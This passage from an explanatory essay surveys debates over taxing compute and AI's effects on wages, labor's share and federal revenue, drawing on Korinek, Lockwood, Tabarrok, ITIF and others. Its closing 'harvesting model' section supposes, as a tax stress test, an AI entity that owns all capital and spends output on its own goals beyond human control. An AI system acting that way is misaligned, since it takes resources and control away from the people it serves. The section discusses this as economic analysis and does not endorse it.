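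A task in this model is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and AI may handle some of the contracts while lawyers handle the rest. Each scenario therefore specifies how much work AI could affect and how much of that work people actually do with it. For mid-2026, the economists put the first number at 14%, based on records of how people use Claude, and the second at 10%, based on Census Bureau surveys of businesses. Multiplying the two gives 1.4% of all work. The scenarios then diverge:

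| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates the work | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

In the rest of AI use, called augmentation, AI helps a worker do the job faster. Whether AI automates or augments makes little difference to overall productivity, but it matters a lot for who gets paid. Suppose a company pays a lawyer $100 to review a contract, and then an AI system does it for $95. The economy saves $5, but the $95 now goes to the owners of capital instead of to labor. If AI had instead helped the lawyer do the review for $95, the economy would have saved the same $5 and the lawyer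 would have received the $95. Automation that saves little can therefore cost workers a lot of income while producing almost no gains that could be used to compensate them.

The scenarios lead to very different economies at the start of 2030:

| Result for 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
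| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario adds about ten months' worth of ordinary growth over four years. In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980, yet unemployment stays at a level Americans would consider normal. Anyone who expects the substantial scenario has a reason to think about how to share AI's gains, but little reason to want to slow automation.

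In the extreme scenario, however, unemployment is higher than its annual peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and cognitive workers who still have jobs earn slightly less than they did in 2026. Electricians and nursing aides do very well because their work, like the waiter's in the restaurant, has become the bottleneck. This is also why the average wage rises, whereas it collapses in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, where machines eventually do the physical work too.

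Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* estimates that US GDP would reach $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices in the extreme scenario, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. Workers as a group would receive about $20 trillion either way, so nearly all of the $11 trillion gain would go to the owners of capital. That would be a large shift for a government that relies on taxing wages.

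Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% ahead. The winners could easily afford to compensate the losers, but no country has ever made transfers of that size in response to a new technology, and the model doesn't cover what would bring them about.

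### How much depends on the assumptions

The authors don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios and say that they aren't predictions. They surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what they expect from AI, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6%. According to Anthropic, around 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. The survey measures public opinion, and the public has no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

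In the model, wages are very sensitive to how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI. If capital is much harder to add, it is 9.2% lower, and if investors can supply any amount at an unchanged return, it is 30.1% higher. This is the same race as in Korinek and Suh's model, but with realistic numbers. It is the most awkward result for a compute tax, because a tax that makes capital scarcer could lower wages. However, the model behind these figures treats chips like any other capital, so it can't be used to distinguish a tax on chips from a tax on factories or warehouses.

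The assumed speed of wage adjustment also affects whether cognitive workers face lower pay or higher unemployment. In the extreme scenario, if their wages adjusted immediately, their pay would fall by 42.2% and their unemployment rate would be 2.6%. If wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but their unemployment rate would reach 24%. The published results are based on a speed in between, because economists disagree about how fast wages respond to a shock like this.

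The September model also looks more cautious than the paper on automated research. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because the model leaves out the loop that drives the singularity in the other paper, in which new ideas lead to better AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this and say their estimate of the effect on innovation is likely a lower bound.

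The model also leaves out demand shortfalls, business cycles, and financial crises. In a downturn, people who lose their jobs spend less, businesses sell less, and more people lose their jobs. Unemployment in the extreme scenario could therefore be worse than 11.9%. On the other hand, the model also omits spending on data center construction, which supports demand.

The model also leaves out policy responses such as extended unemployment benefits, worker retraining and a compute tax, so its scenarios can show the problem a compute tax might address but not whether the tax would help.

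Anthropic lists other doubts from economists who read an early draft. Some questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, since cheaper services may attract enough new customers to keep everyone busy. Some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what is visible in the data. More than one suspected the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek and his colleagues say that none of the three scenarios can be ruled out today, and that it may become clearer within a year or two which one the country is heading for.

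## Could AI shrink the revenue governments rely on?

In the extreme scenario for 2030, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital. A government that mostly taxes work would miss much of that income. Korinek's revenue argument for a compute tax is based on this concern. In their January article, Korinek and Lockwood estimate that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxing labor.

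Payroll taxes, which help pay for Social Security and Medicare, bring in about 36% of federal tax revenue. Individual income taxes bring in about 49%. Roughly a fifth of that comes from business and investment income, and the rest, about 39% of federal tax revenue, comes mostly from wages and retirement income. Payroll taxes and this larger part of the income tax together make up about 75% of federal tax revenue. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, gives a higher figure of 84% for 2024 because it counts the whole individual income tax.

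Payroll taxes are the most exposed, because they fall only on pay and self-employment earnings. Income tax can still apply when a dollar goes to a shareholder as a dividend instead of to a worker as pay. Suppose employing a bookkeeper costs a company $60,000 a year, of which about $8,500 goes to payroll taxes and $4,500 to the bookkeeper's income tax. If the company switches to software that costs almost nothing to run, its profit rises by $60,000. The government loses $13,000 in taxes on the bookkeeper's work but collects $12,600 more in corporate tax, at 21%.

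How much more the government collects depends partly on who owns the shares. If the company pays the remaining $47,400 to wealthy shareholders who owe the top rate of 23.8%, the government collects another $11,300 and gains far more than it loses. If the shares sit in retirement accounts, it collects nothing more for now. If competitors buy the same software and everyone cuts prices, there may be no extra profit to tax. In all three cases, payroll tax revenue falls by $8,500.

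Price and Suresh simulate AI sold at monopoly prices and AI sold at cost. They find that even with monopoly profits, corporate taxes would not replace the lost labor taxes unless Congress raised rates substantially. Corporate rates would have to roughly double to match those on labor. The bookkeeper's case looks better for revenue because bookkeepers pay little income tax. Much of the income tax revenue comes from highly paid office workers, whose jobs AI may also replace.

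Tax revenue in other rich countries also depends on labor, though somewhat less. Personal income taxes and social security contributions each supply about a quarter of tax revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*.

### The most a labor tax can raise

In their technical paper, Korinek and Lockwood work out the most a government could collect by taxing labor. A tax of 0% raises nothing, and so does a tax of 100%, because nobody would work for pay. Revenue peaks somewhere in between, and economists call this relationship between the tax rate and revenue the Laffer curve.

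Let α be capital's share of output, so that labor's share is 1 − α. Let τ be the tax rate on labor income, and let ε measure how strongly people respond to it. If the part of each dollar that workers keep shrinks by 1%, they work ε% less. Revenue is the tax rate times labor's share times output, Y:

R = τ(1 − α)Y

A higher tax rate reduces work, in proportion to (1 − τ)^ε. In the kind of economy Korinek and Lockwood assume, 1% less work reduces output by only (1 − α)%, because capital does the rest. Holding the capital stock and any consumption tax constant, revenue is therefore proportional to

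τ(1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α))

At the peak, a slightly higher rate gains as much from each dollar of wages as it loses through lower output. In symbols, 1/τ = ε(1 − α)/(1 − τ), which gives a revenue-maximizing rate of

τ* = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Multiplying this rate by labor's share gives the maximum revenue as a share of output:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

As α approaches one, the top of this fraction goes to zero and the bottom goes to one, so the maximum share goes to zero. With ε = 0.5, it falls like this:

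| Labor share | Revenue-maximizing tax rate | Maximum revenue as a share of output | Output needed to collect as much money as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% | – |
| 45.2% | 82% | 37% | 25% higher |
| 20% | 91% | 18% | 2.5 times as high |
| 5% | 98% | 5% | 9.5 times as high |

The 45.2% is the labor share in the extreme scenario, where output is 32.4% higher than without AI. The maximum revenue falls by a fifth as a share of output, but output only needs to be 25% higher to make up for that. For every $100 of output without AI, the most the government could collect therefore rises from $46.20 to $48.80, or by about 6%. The formula uses output after people have cut back their work, so this assumes that output is still 32.4% higher at these very high tax rates.

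No government comes near these rates. Korinek and Lockwood put total US taxes, including state and local ones, at around 25% of GDP. By their formula, with ε = 0.5, a labor tax alone could raise that much until labor's share fell to about 29%, though only at a rate of 87.5%. The result is more useful for showing the direction of change than for forecasting when revenue would fall short.

At today's tax rates, labor-tax revenue moves with total labor income. Since that income barely changes in the extreme scenario, the government would collect about as much from labor as it would without AI, but this revenue would be a quarter smaller as a share of GDP.

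It might collect somewhat less than that, because income tax rates rise with income. The workers who lose in this scenario are in cognitive occupations, which pay more on average. Moving the same total pay from higher tax brackets to lower ones reduces income tax revenue. Payroll taxes would be less affected and could even gain, since Social Security taxes apply only up to a maximum salary.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

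Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the focus on labor's share makes the problem look larger than it is. He summarized his calculations in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He assumes that without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year and labor would receive 60% of income. If AI raises growth to 5%, labor's share can fall to about 45% in ten years before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. If growth reaches 10%, it can fall to 28%.

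Tabarrok then estimates how much the government would have to transfer to workers to make up any loss, under three views of AI. The last column below applies his numbers to a tax on labor income at an unchanged flat rate.

| View of AI | Growth per year | Labor share after ten years | Transfer needed, share of GDP | Labor-tax revenue, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces some work but saves little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% | −5% |
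| Also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None | +5% |
| Replaces most work, with very fast growth | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% | −19% |

In the fastest-growing case, labor taxes bring in 19% less even though the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been. But capital income has roughly quadrupled, so if the tax on labor was 25%, the government could replace the lost revenue with a tax of less than 3% on the additional capital income. In the slow-growth case, workers lose less, but the lost revenue is harder to replace because AI has created almost no new income to tax, as with the contract review that an AI system does for $95 instead of $100.

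Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, used the published code from Korinek and his colleagues to extend their three scenarios to ten years. Only the modest scenario required a transfer to workers as a whole. He also thinks their estimate that compensating cognitive workers would take 9% of GDP is too pessimistic. Over ten years, many accountants will retire and young people will train as nurses instead of accountants, so fewer workers will have to change careers than in the original model, which runs only to 2030.

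As precedents, he cites US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's payments to slaveowners when it abolished slavery, which were about 5% of GDP. Both are well below 9%, and neither was permanent.

Part of Tabarrok's answer is to shift taxes from labor to consumption. He calculates that when labor's share of income is 45%, each dollar shifted saves workers 55 cents, because owners of capital pay that amount instead. Federal payroll taxes come to about 6% of GDP, so the government could shift a large amount. This would be a major tax reform, much like the one Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Tabarrok disagrees more with the pessimists about how much workers will lose than with Korinek and Lockwood about how the tax system should change.

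*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by ITIF, the think tank that opposes taxing compute, models the tax base. The model starts with a labor share of 57% and tax revenue of $4.7 trillion. If the labor share stays the same, growth raises revenue to $4.9 trillion a year later. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion, the labor share would have to drop to about 52% in that year. For revenue to stay below that level, the labor share would have to fall to about 47% in the second year and 21% by the tenth.

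ITIF calls such a collapse close to implausible, but its test is too easy to pass. The growth rate behind these numbers, over 4% a year, evidently includes inflation, so $4.7 trillion would buy much less after ten years than at the start. Revenue would also have fallen from about 17% of GDP to about 11%, a drop of more than a third, before ITIF's model showed any erosion.

In another way, ITIF understates its own case. Its model subtracts the tax on every dollar that labor loses but leaves out the tax on that dollar when it becomes profit. If the model included corporate and capital gains taxes, the labor share would have to fall even further to reduce revenue in dollars.

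### How low labor's share is now

ITIF also bases its confidence on history. Labor's share of US income stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, and declined by an average of only 0.1% a year. But the 2023 share, 57%, was at the bottom of that range, and Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reported in September that workers' share was at a record low.

Labor's share of income looks higher or lower depending on what economists count. In a hypothetical economy with $100 of income, employees receive $50 in pay and benefits. Self-employed people make $10, of which $7 is a fair wage for their work and $3 is a return on their vans and tools. Businesses and landlords receive the other $40. Of the $100, $16 goes to replacing equipment and buildings that wear out.

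Employee compensation is then 50% of income. Including pay for the work of the self-employed raises labor's share to 57%, and leaving out the $16 needed to maintain the capital stock raises it to 68%. Economists have to estimate how to split the $10 between labor and capital, because a plumber who owns a business doesn't record which part of the profit is wages.

The gap between gross and net measures matters more as businesses buy more equipment that quickly wears out or becomes outdated, such as AI chips. Labor's share of gross income can fall while its share of net income stays the same. Statisticians have also changed the accounts, for example by treating software and research as investment instead of a running cost, which increases measured capital income.

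None of the measures matches the tax base exactly either. Employee benefits, for example, include employers' health insurance contributions, which aren't subject to payroll taxes. A record low in one series is therefore weak evidence that AI has begun to reduce revenue, especially since labor's share was already slowly falling before AI was widely used.

### Growth without much extra revenue

Budget forecasters mostly expect AI to increase federal revenue in dollars. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, look 30 years ahead, starting from a Congressional Budget Office forecast in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175%. They add four versions of AI to it:

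| Scenario | Added productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt reduction after 30 years, in points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | 39 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | The top fifth | 49 |
| Job losses, with some new jobs | 0.5 points | The top fifth | About 49 |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | Capital owners in the top fifth | 49 |

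Growth helps the budget in every case, but not mainly through taxes. Of the 39-point improvement in the shared-growth scenario, 30 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only two from higher revenue relative to GDP. Social Security checks, for instance, rise with prices after a person retires, so they fall behind other people's incomes. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this continue for decades, and say that if it doesn't, part of the improvement is illusory.

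The displacement scenario is the closest to Korinek's concern. GDP ends up about 35% higher, but the debt falls no further than in the scenario with rising inequality and half the productivity growth. This is because Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects 15% of the new capital income, compared with an average of 25.9% of the top fifth's total income. At 25.9%, the debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49.

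Their estimate may still overstate revenue, because it adds capital income to existing income and leaves out the taxes lost when a displaced worker's pay becomes profit. They think this loss might be small if the displaced workers earn low wages, but in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios AI affects office and professional workers first.

Gordon and Patel use these results to argue for taxing capital more effectively instead of taxing AI. The results support that argument, but not their claim that debt falls most when income shifts from labor to capital. Debt falls just as much when the gains go to the top fifth through both wages and profits, and the shift to capital cuts the benefit of faster growth nearly in half.

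The 15% rate is open to dispute. Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* puts the top federal rate at about 40% for both labor and capital. For capital, this is roughly the combined tax when profits go straight to a top-bracket shareholder. The company pays 21% and the shareholder pays 23.8% of what remains, for a total of 39.8%. But shareholders can defer capital gains tax until they sell, and their heirs may never pay it. Companies can also write off new equipment quickly. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a tax rate of only about 6% on equipment investment that earns only a normal return, so the lower figures are more realistic for a business buying chips.

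Iselin and Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale similarly project that rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). If labor and capital kept their present shares of income, the gain would be about twice as large. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the $216 billion with a forecast deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030.

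*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) models an exceptional productivity boom that reduces annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%. Effects specific to AI could reverse more than half of that improvement. They include the shift toward capital, longer lives, higher interest rates, more defense spending and support for people who lose their jobs. The cost of that support could vary widely. An earlier Yale study that Fortune (2026) covered used figures from $5,500 a person, in line with spending on the unemployed, to $42,400, in line with spending on retirees.

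Price and Suresh are more pessimistic, partly because they consider what happens if displaced workers never find new jobs. They model AI replacing 10% of the workforce and, as a hypothetical extreme, all of it. They compare the drop in federal revenue to that in a recession, even if displaced workers look for and find new jobs at similar pay. If AI is cheap and widely available, falling prices could also reduce revenue in dollars while the economy produces as much as before. The government's debt would not shrink with prices, so it would be harder to repay.

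### Why the share may matter even if the money holds up

Korinek and Lockwood accept that labor earnings could rise in absolute terms while labor's share of income falls. But they argue that the usual ways of judging social welfare give weight to relative inequality, so a government may want new sources of revenue even if its labor taxes raise as much as before.

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 with or without AI, while an investor's income rises from $400,000 to $726,000, in line with total capital income in the extreme scenario. An extra dollar is worth as much to the worker as before, but less to the investor. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a common assumption in economics, it was worth 6.7 times as much to the worker as to the investor before AI and is worth 12 times as much afterward. This strengthens the case for redistribution, even though nobody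 is poorer.

This argument will not persuade someone who thinks the government owes workers only protection from losses, which is the standard Tabarrok's calculations use. Dynan and colleagues describe the same disagreement over public benefits. Some people want benefits to guarantee a minimum, while others want them to keep up with everyone else's incomes. Federal revenue has shown no trend as a share of GDP for six decades, so Congress has behaved more as if the share matters.

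Whatever one's view of inequality, governments could also face higher costs because public services compete for workers with the rest of the economy. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations are 33.6% higher than without AI. Cheaper office work would offset some of the cost, but a program that pays for the same hours of home care would need about a third more money. Labor taxes at today's rates would bring in no more than before.

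## When do Korinek and Lockwood think compute should be taxed?

If taxes on labor can't keep up with the economy, governments will need to tax something else. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption in Stage 1, while people still do most of the buying. In Stage 2, a consumption tax would miss whatever AI systems use for their own purposes, so the government would have to tax the systems' capital directly, and that capital may be mainly compute.

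Korinek and Lockwood set no date for either stage. In their January article, they wrote that Stage 1 might already be starting. They called Stage 2 hypothetical and used it to stress-test the tax system.

### Why they would tax consumption first

People pay a consumption tax when they spend, whether the money comes from wages or savings. Under a 25% tax on all purchases, a worker who earns $100,000 and spends it all gets $80,000 worth of goods and pays $20,000 in tax. A retiree who spends $100,000 of savings gets the same amount of goods and pays the same tax. The government could get the same result with a 20% tax on wages and a one-time 20% levy on the wealth people already have. In general, a constant consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on both wages and initial wealth.

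Unlike a wage tax, a consumption tax also reaches the owners of capital. An open levy on wealth would reach them too, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because owners would call it expropriation and investors would expect the government to do it again. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that a surprise increase in a consumption tax works in a similar way, because the money people have already saved buys less.

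Taxing the yearly return on investments also reaches owners, but it changes the reward for saving. Suppose a worker has $100 of pay and can either spend it now or invest it for 30 years at 5%:

| Tax | Goods bought now | Goods bought after 30 years | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $432 | 4.3 times as much |
| 25% on consumption | $80 | $346 | 4.3 times as much |
| 20% on wages | $80 | $346 | 4.3 times as much |
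| 20% on investment returns | $100 | $324 | 3.2 times as much |

Taxing normal returns discourages saving, so the economy ends up with fewer buildings and machines. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government could abolish any such tax, raise the consumption tax and adjust the wage tax to keep its revenue and the incentive to work unchanged. This would make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

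The proof depends on the strong assumptions that people can borrow freely, that they never become more or less productive relative to each other, and that they are all equally willing to shift spending over time. A young nurse who can't get a loan gains nothing from untaxed investment returns but pays the higher consumption tax right away. Korinek and Lockwood also note that Peter Diamond, one of the two economists behind the production efficiency result, later recommended with Emmanuel Saez that governments tax capital income, including the normal return.

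Consumption taxes usually weigh most on poor households, because those households spend most of what they earn. In the model, the government avoids this by dividing the revenue equally among everyone. It could also tax each person's income minus savings, at rates that rise with the amount spent. But the rates would have to be high. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of 37.5% to replace all US taxes, which would bring a $100 grocery bill to $137.50.

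### A tax on a drug company's computing

A separate argument against a compute tax is that it can make production less efficient. Compute is a business input, and taxing it changes how companies do their work, whereas a tax on investment returns changes how much people save.

A drug company might have two ways to search for a new antibiotic. The first takes $40 million of computing and $20 million of laboratory work, for a total of $60 million. The second takes $10 million of computing and $52 million of laboratory work, for a total of $62 million. Without a tax, the company chooses the first. A 10% tax on computing raises the totals to $64 million and $63 million, so the company switches to the second. It spends $3 million more than before, but the government collects only $1 million. The other $2 million is the extra cost of a method the company would not otherwise have chosen.

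If the company sells 100,000 courses of the drug and prices them to cover its costs, each course costs $30 more, and only $10 of that is tax. A $10 tax on each course at the pharmacy would have raised the same $1 million without affecting how the company does its research.

Companies with a drug patent often charge what they think buyers will pay, whatever the research cost, so the compute tax may not affect the price of existing drugs. But it reduces the profit a company expects from future drugs. The company then drops projects that were barely worth pursuing, and patients are worse off when nobody develops those drugs.

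In a June post for Economic Forces, Brian Albrecht applies this argument to the whole economy. Companies use computing for weather forecasting, fraud detection, medical imaging and logistics, and a compute tax would raise the cost of all of them. Albrecht favors letting companies produce as efficiently as possible and redistributing afterward.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, put the objection in more practical terms when he spoke to the Wall Street Journal. He pointed to the useful things companies already do with AI and asked, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" Critics also called the tax too blunt, according to PYMNTS. It would tax an hour of computing the same amount whether a company used it to find a new drug or to replace a call center. ITIF adds that higher costs would discourage small firms in particular from adopting AI.

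Albrecht overstates how much the tax would build up along the supply chain. He compares it to a 10% tariff on car parts that becomes an effective 30% tax on the finished car. In the drug example, the 10% compute tax raises the company's costs by 5%. If the government taxes each hour of computing only once, a 10% tax can't raise a company's costs by more than 10%, even if the company buys only computing. Taxes on the price of AI services are more likely to accumulate. If a developer sells tokens to a software firm, which resells them to the drug company, a 5% tax on each sale adds up to 10.25%.

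Korinek and Lockwood also illustrate the higher costs in other industries by comparing compute with steel, which went into railways, ships and machines. They called a compute tax "self-defeating" because it could slow the productivity growth that helps pay for public spending. Taken literally, this means the government would lose more from slower growth than it collects from the tax. They don't calculate whether this would happen, and it would presumably depend on the tax rate.

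### How they sort the AI taxes

In the NBER version of their paper, Korinek and Lockwood match each proposed AI tax to an ordinary tax on capital or consumption:

| Tax | Works like a tax on | When to use it | Their advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Capital | Mainly Stage 2 | Exempt AI development; tax AGI entities |
| Robot tax | Capital | Mainly Stage 2 | Tax only robots that AGI systems own |
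| Token tax | Consumption | Stage 1 | Use value-added tax, with exemptions for businesses |
| Robot services tax | Consumption | Stage 1 | Tax the service when the customer receives it |
| Digital services tax | Consumption | Stage 1 | Add to existing value-added taxes |

When a household pays a company to send a cleaning robot, the household would pay the robot services tax, while the company would pay the robot tax and might buy fewer robots in response. A token tax counts as a consumption tax only if businesses are exempt. If the drug company has to pay the token tax, the effect is much the same as taxing the company's computing.

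Korinek and Lockwood group taxes on consumers' use of compute with token taxes. Their objection to compute taxes therefore applies to hardware and business use, and a person renting a cloud computer to play video games could reasonably pay a tax on it.

Albrecht thinks the business exemption makes the tax an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services, which he would not call a compute tax. The disagreement is mostly over names, because Korinek and Lockwood want to collect the tax through existing sales and value-added taxes.

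Economists usually favor taxing most goods at the same rate, but Korinek and Lockwood expect the case for this to weaken as labor becomes less important. Today, governments keep taxes moderate to avoid discouraging work. If work mattered less, they could raise consumption taxes much higher, and people would have more reason to dodge them. A government might then put higher rates on digital services such as chatbots, which are easy to monitor, than on goods that people can buy on the black market.

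Another of their arguments supports lower taxes on some AI services. A high consumption tax encourages people to do things for themselves, for example by washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax goods that save time less than goods that take up time. A chatbot that fills in someone's tax return saves time and an AI companion that someone talks to all evening takes it up, but a single token tax would treat them alike.

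### When a compute tax is the second-best option

Governments can raise consumption taxes only so far, because people avoid them by hiding purchases or doing more things for themselves. If the tax has reached its practical limit and wealth is still very unequal, Korinek and Lockwood find that the government should also tax the normal return to capital. This is the case in which they accept a compute tax during Stage 1, as a second-best option.

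The reasoning depends on the waste from a tax growing roughly with the square of its rate. If a 1% tax on returns wastes $1 million, a 10% tax wastes about $100 million but raises only about ten times as much money. The first percentage point therefore redistributes money with very little waste. The government should keep raising the rate until the harm to saving outweighs the benefit of sharing more of the income.

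The condition may be easier to meet in the United States than it sounds, because Korinek and Lockwood note that consumption taxes play only a minor role at the federal level. If Congress will not pass a national consumption tax, the best option in their model is unavailable. They advise building a better consumption tax system instead of accepting this limit. In their January article, they advise governments to avoid taxing AI capital in the short term and do not mention the exception in the technical paper.

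Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026), a reply to Albrecht, uses a more urgent version of the second-best argument. The blog's author agrees that a compute tax has significant costs and is not the best tax in normal times. But a tax with large side effects may be better than no tax if the better taxes are already raising nearly as much as they can and the government still risks a debt spiral, in which it borrows ever more to pay interest on its debt. This makes compute an emergency source of revenue, a much narrower role than most supporters have in mind.

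Even in an emergency, Korinek and Lockwood's result doesn't support taxing compute rather than other capital. Their model has only one kind of capital, so it doesn't cover what happens when the government taxes chips but not trucks or warehouses. Companies would invest more in the untaxed kinds, even where chips were more useful. If the government needs to tax capital, a broad tax on all of it would usually do less damage than a tax on chips alone.

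Economic rents give a better reason to single out compute. If a resource is in fixed supply, taxing its owners doesn't reduce the amount available. Korinek and Lockwood consider a government that can't distinguish rents from the normal return on capital and has to tax both at the same rate. When consumption taxes are limited, the best rate is higher than it would be without the rents. Owners of scarce chips might earn such rents for a while. But people can build more chips, and Korinek and Lockwood warn against treating capital as fixed when it is scarce only in the short run.

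### Does automation weaken the case against taxing capital?

A more fundamental challenge came in December 2025 from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell, the economist who reviewed growth theory with Korinek, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

The usual argument against taxing capital is that it hurts workers. Workers need tools, so a tax that reduces the number of tools makes them less productive and lowers their pay. Trammell and Patel agree that this has been true so far. When the rich accumulate capital, workers have more tools, which makes their labor more valuable and each additional tool less valuable. Wages therefore rise and returns on capital fall, which keeps inequality in check.

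If machines can do every task, they no longer need workers. Adding more machines then doesn't reduce returns much or raise wages, as in Korinek and Suh's model, so a tax on capital can't hurt workers by leaving them with fewer tools. Income goes to whoever owns the machines. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. They conclude that a globally coordinated, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

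They expect the tax to be much more inefficient than it is today, because growth in a fully automated economy comes from accumulating capital. If people save less, the economy ends up smaller and also grows more slowly from then on. Trammell and Patel would accept that loss to limit inequality.

In January 2026 they added a note that brings them closer to Korinek and Lockwood. In an economy that runs entirely on capital, they wrote, the government could tax consumption at a flat rate and share the revenue equally without discouraging saving. They still prefer to tax capital because a consumption tax would not stop ownership, and the power it brings, from becoming concentrated. Rich people could also postpone their spending until a later government cut the rate. The two sides disagree largely about whether a government should care only about how much people can buy or also about who owns the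 capital.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, answered that full automation is an extreme case and that policy has to work during the decades before it, when people still earn wages and a tax on capital still reduces those wages.

Korinek argues that savers can avoid the tax by investing less. They want a certain return for putting off spending, perhaps 3% to 5% a year. If a tax pushes their return below that, they spend their money instead of investing it, and the economy has fewer machines. The remaining machines earn more, until savers again get the return they want. Workers then pay for the tax through lower wages.

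Suppose savers want 4% after tax and machines lose 5% of their value each year. A $100 machine has to earn $9 a year. If the government taxes the return after wear at 20%, the machine has to earn $10 to cover $5 of wear, $1 of tax and the saver's $4. In the kind of economy Korinek and Lockwood assume, with 40% of income going to capital, the stock of machines eventually falls by 16%, and output and wages fall by 6.8%. For every $100 the economy used to produce, workers lose $4.07 in wages and the government collects $3.73. Even if the government gives workers all of that money, they are slightly worse off.

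The government still gains revenue overall. If its other taxes take 25% of output, they bring in $1.70 less because the economy is smaller, which leaves the government with about $2.03 of the $3.73. In this example, taxing capital is a poor way to help workers, but it does raise money. The example leaves out effects on long-run growth, which would make the result worse.

Albrecht also points out a tension in Trammell and Patel's argument. They expect inequality to explode because robots can build more robots and investors can put them anywhere. But if capital responds this readily to high returns, it will also respond readily to a tax. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital to another country, but they could still choose not to accumulate it.

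This objection is strong for chips. Owners bear much of the tax until the stock of machines shrinks by 16%. If machines wear out at 5% a year, that reduction would take more than three years, even if owners replaced nothing. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose about 30% of their value each year. At that rate, the same reduction would take about six months.

Albrecht's argument is weaker once wages no longer depend on capital. People with no wages can't lose them to a tax, although slower growth can still hurt them if they live on the tax revenue. Even then, he argues, taxing capital wouldn't be the only option, because the government could still tax consumption or land. In an interview Patel published in June 2026, Trammell also said the government could tax consumption.

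Neither side makes a good case for taxing compute specifically. Trammell and Patel want rates that rise with a person's wealth, but under a tax on chips, a teachers' pension fund would pay as much per chip as a billionaire. Albrecht's argument for waiting depends on owners eventually spending their money, but Korinek and Lockwood designed Stage 2 for the case where owners don't.

### The harvesting model

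In Stage 2, Korinek and Lockwood imagine a single AI entity that owns all the capital in the economy. It uses some of the economy's output for its own goals, such as exploring space, and the government can't tax that spending. It reinvests whatever is left after tax. People own nothing and earn no wages, so they live entirely on the tax revenue. The government has to decide how much to take each year, as a forester decides how much of a growing forest to cut.

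Let K be the AI's capital, and A the amount of output and leftover capital that each dollar of it becomes after a year. The AI spends a share 1 − γ of this on its own goals, where γ measures how much it values next year compared with this one. Each dollar therefore becomes G = γA dollars that the government can tax. With a tax rate of τ, people's consumption in year t is

c(t) = τG × K(t)

and the AI starts the next year with

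K(t + 1) = (1 − τ)G × K(t)

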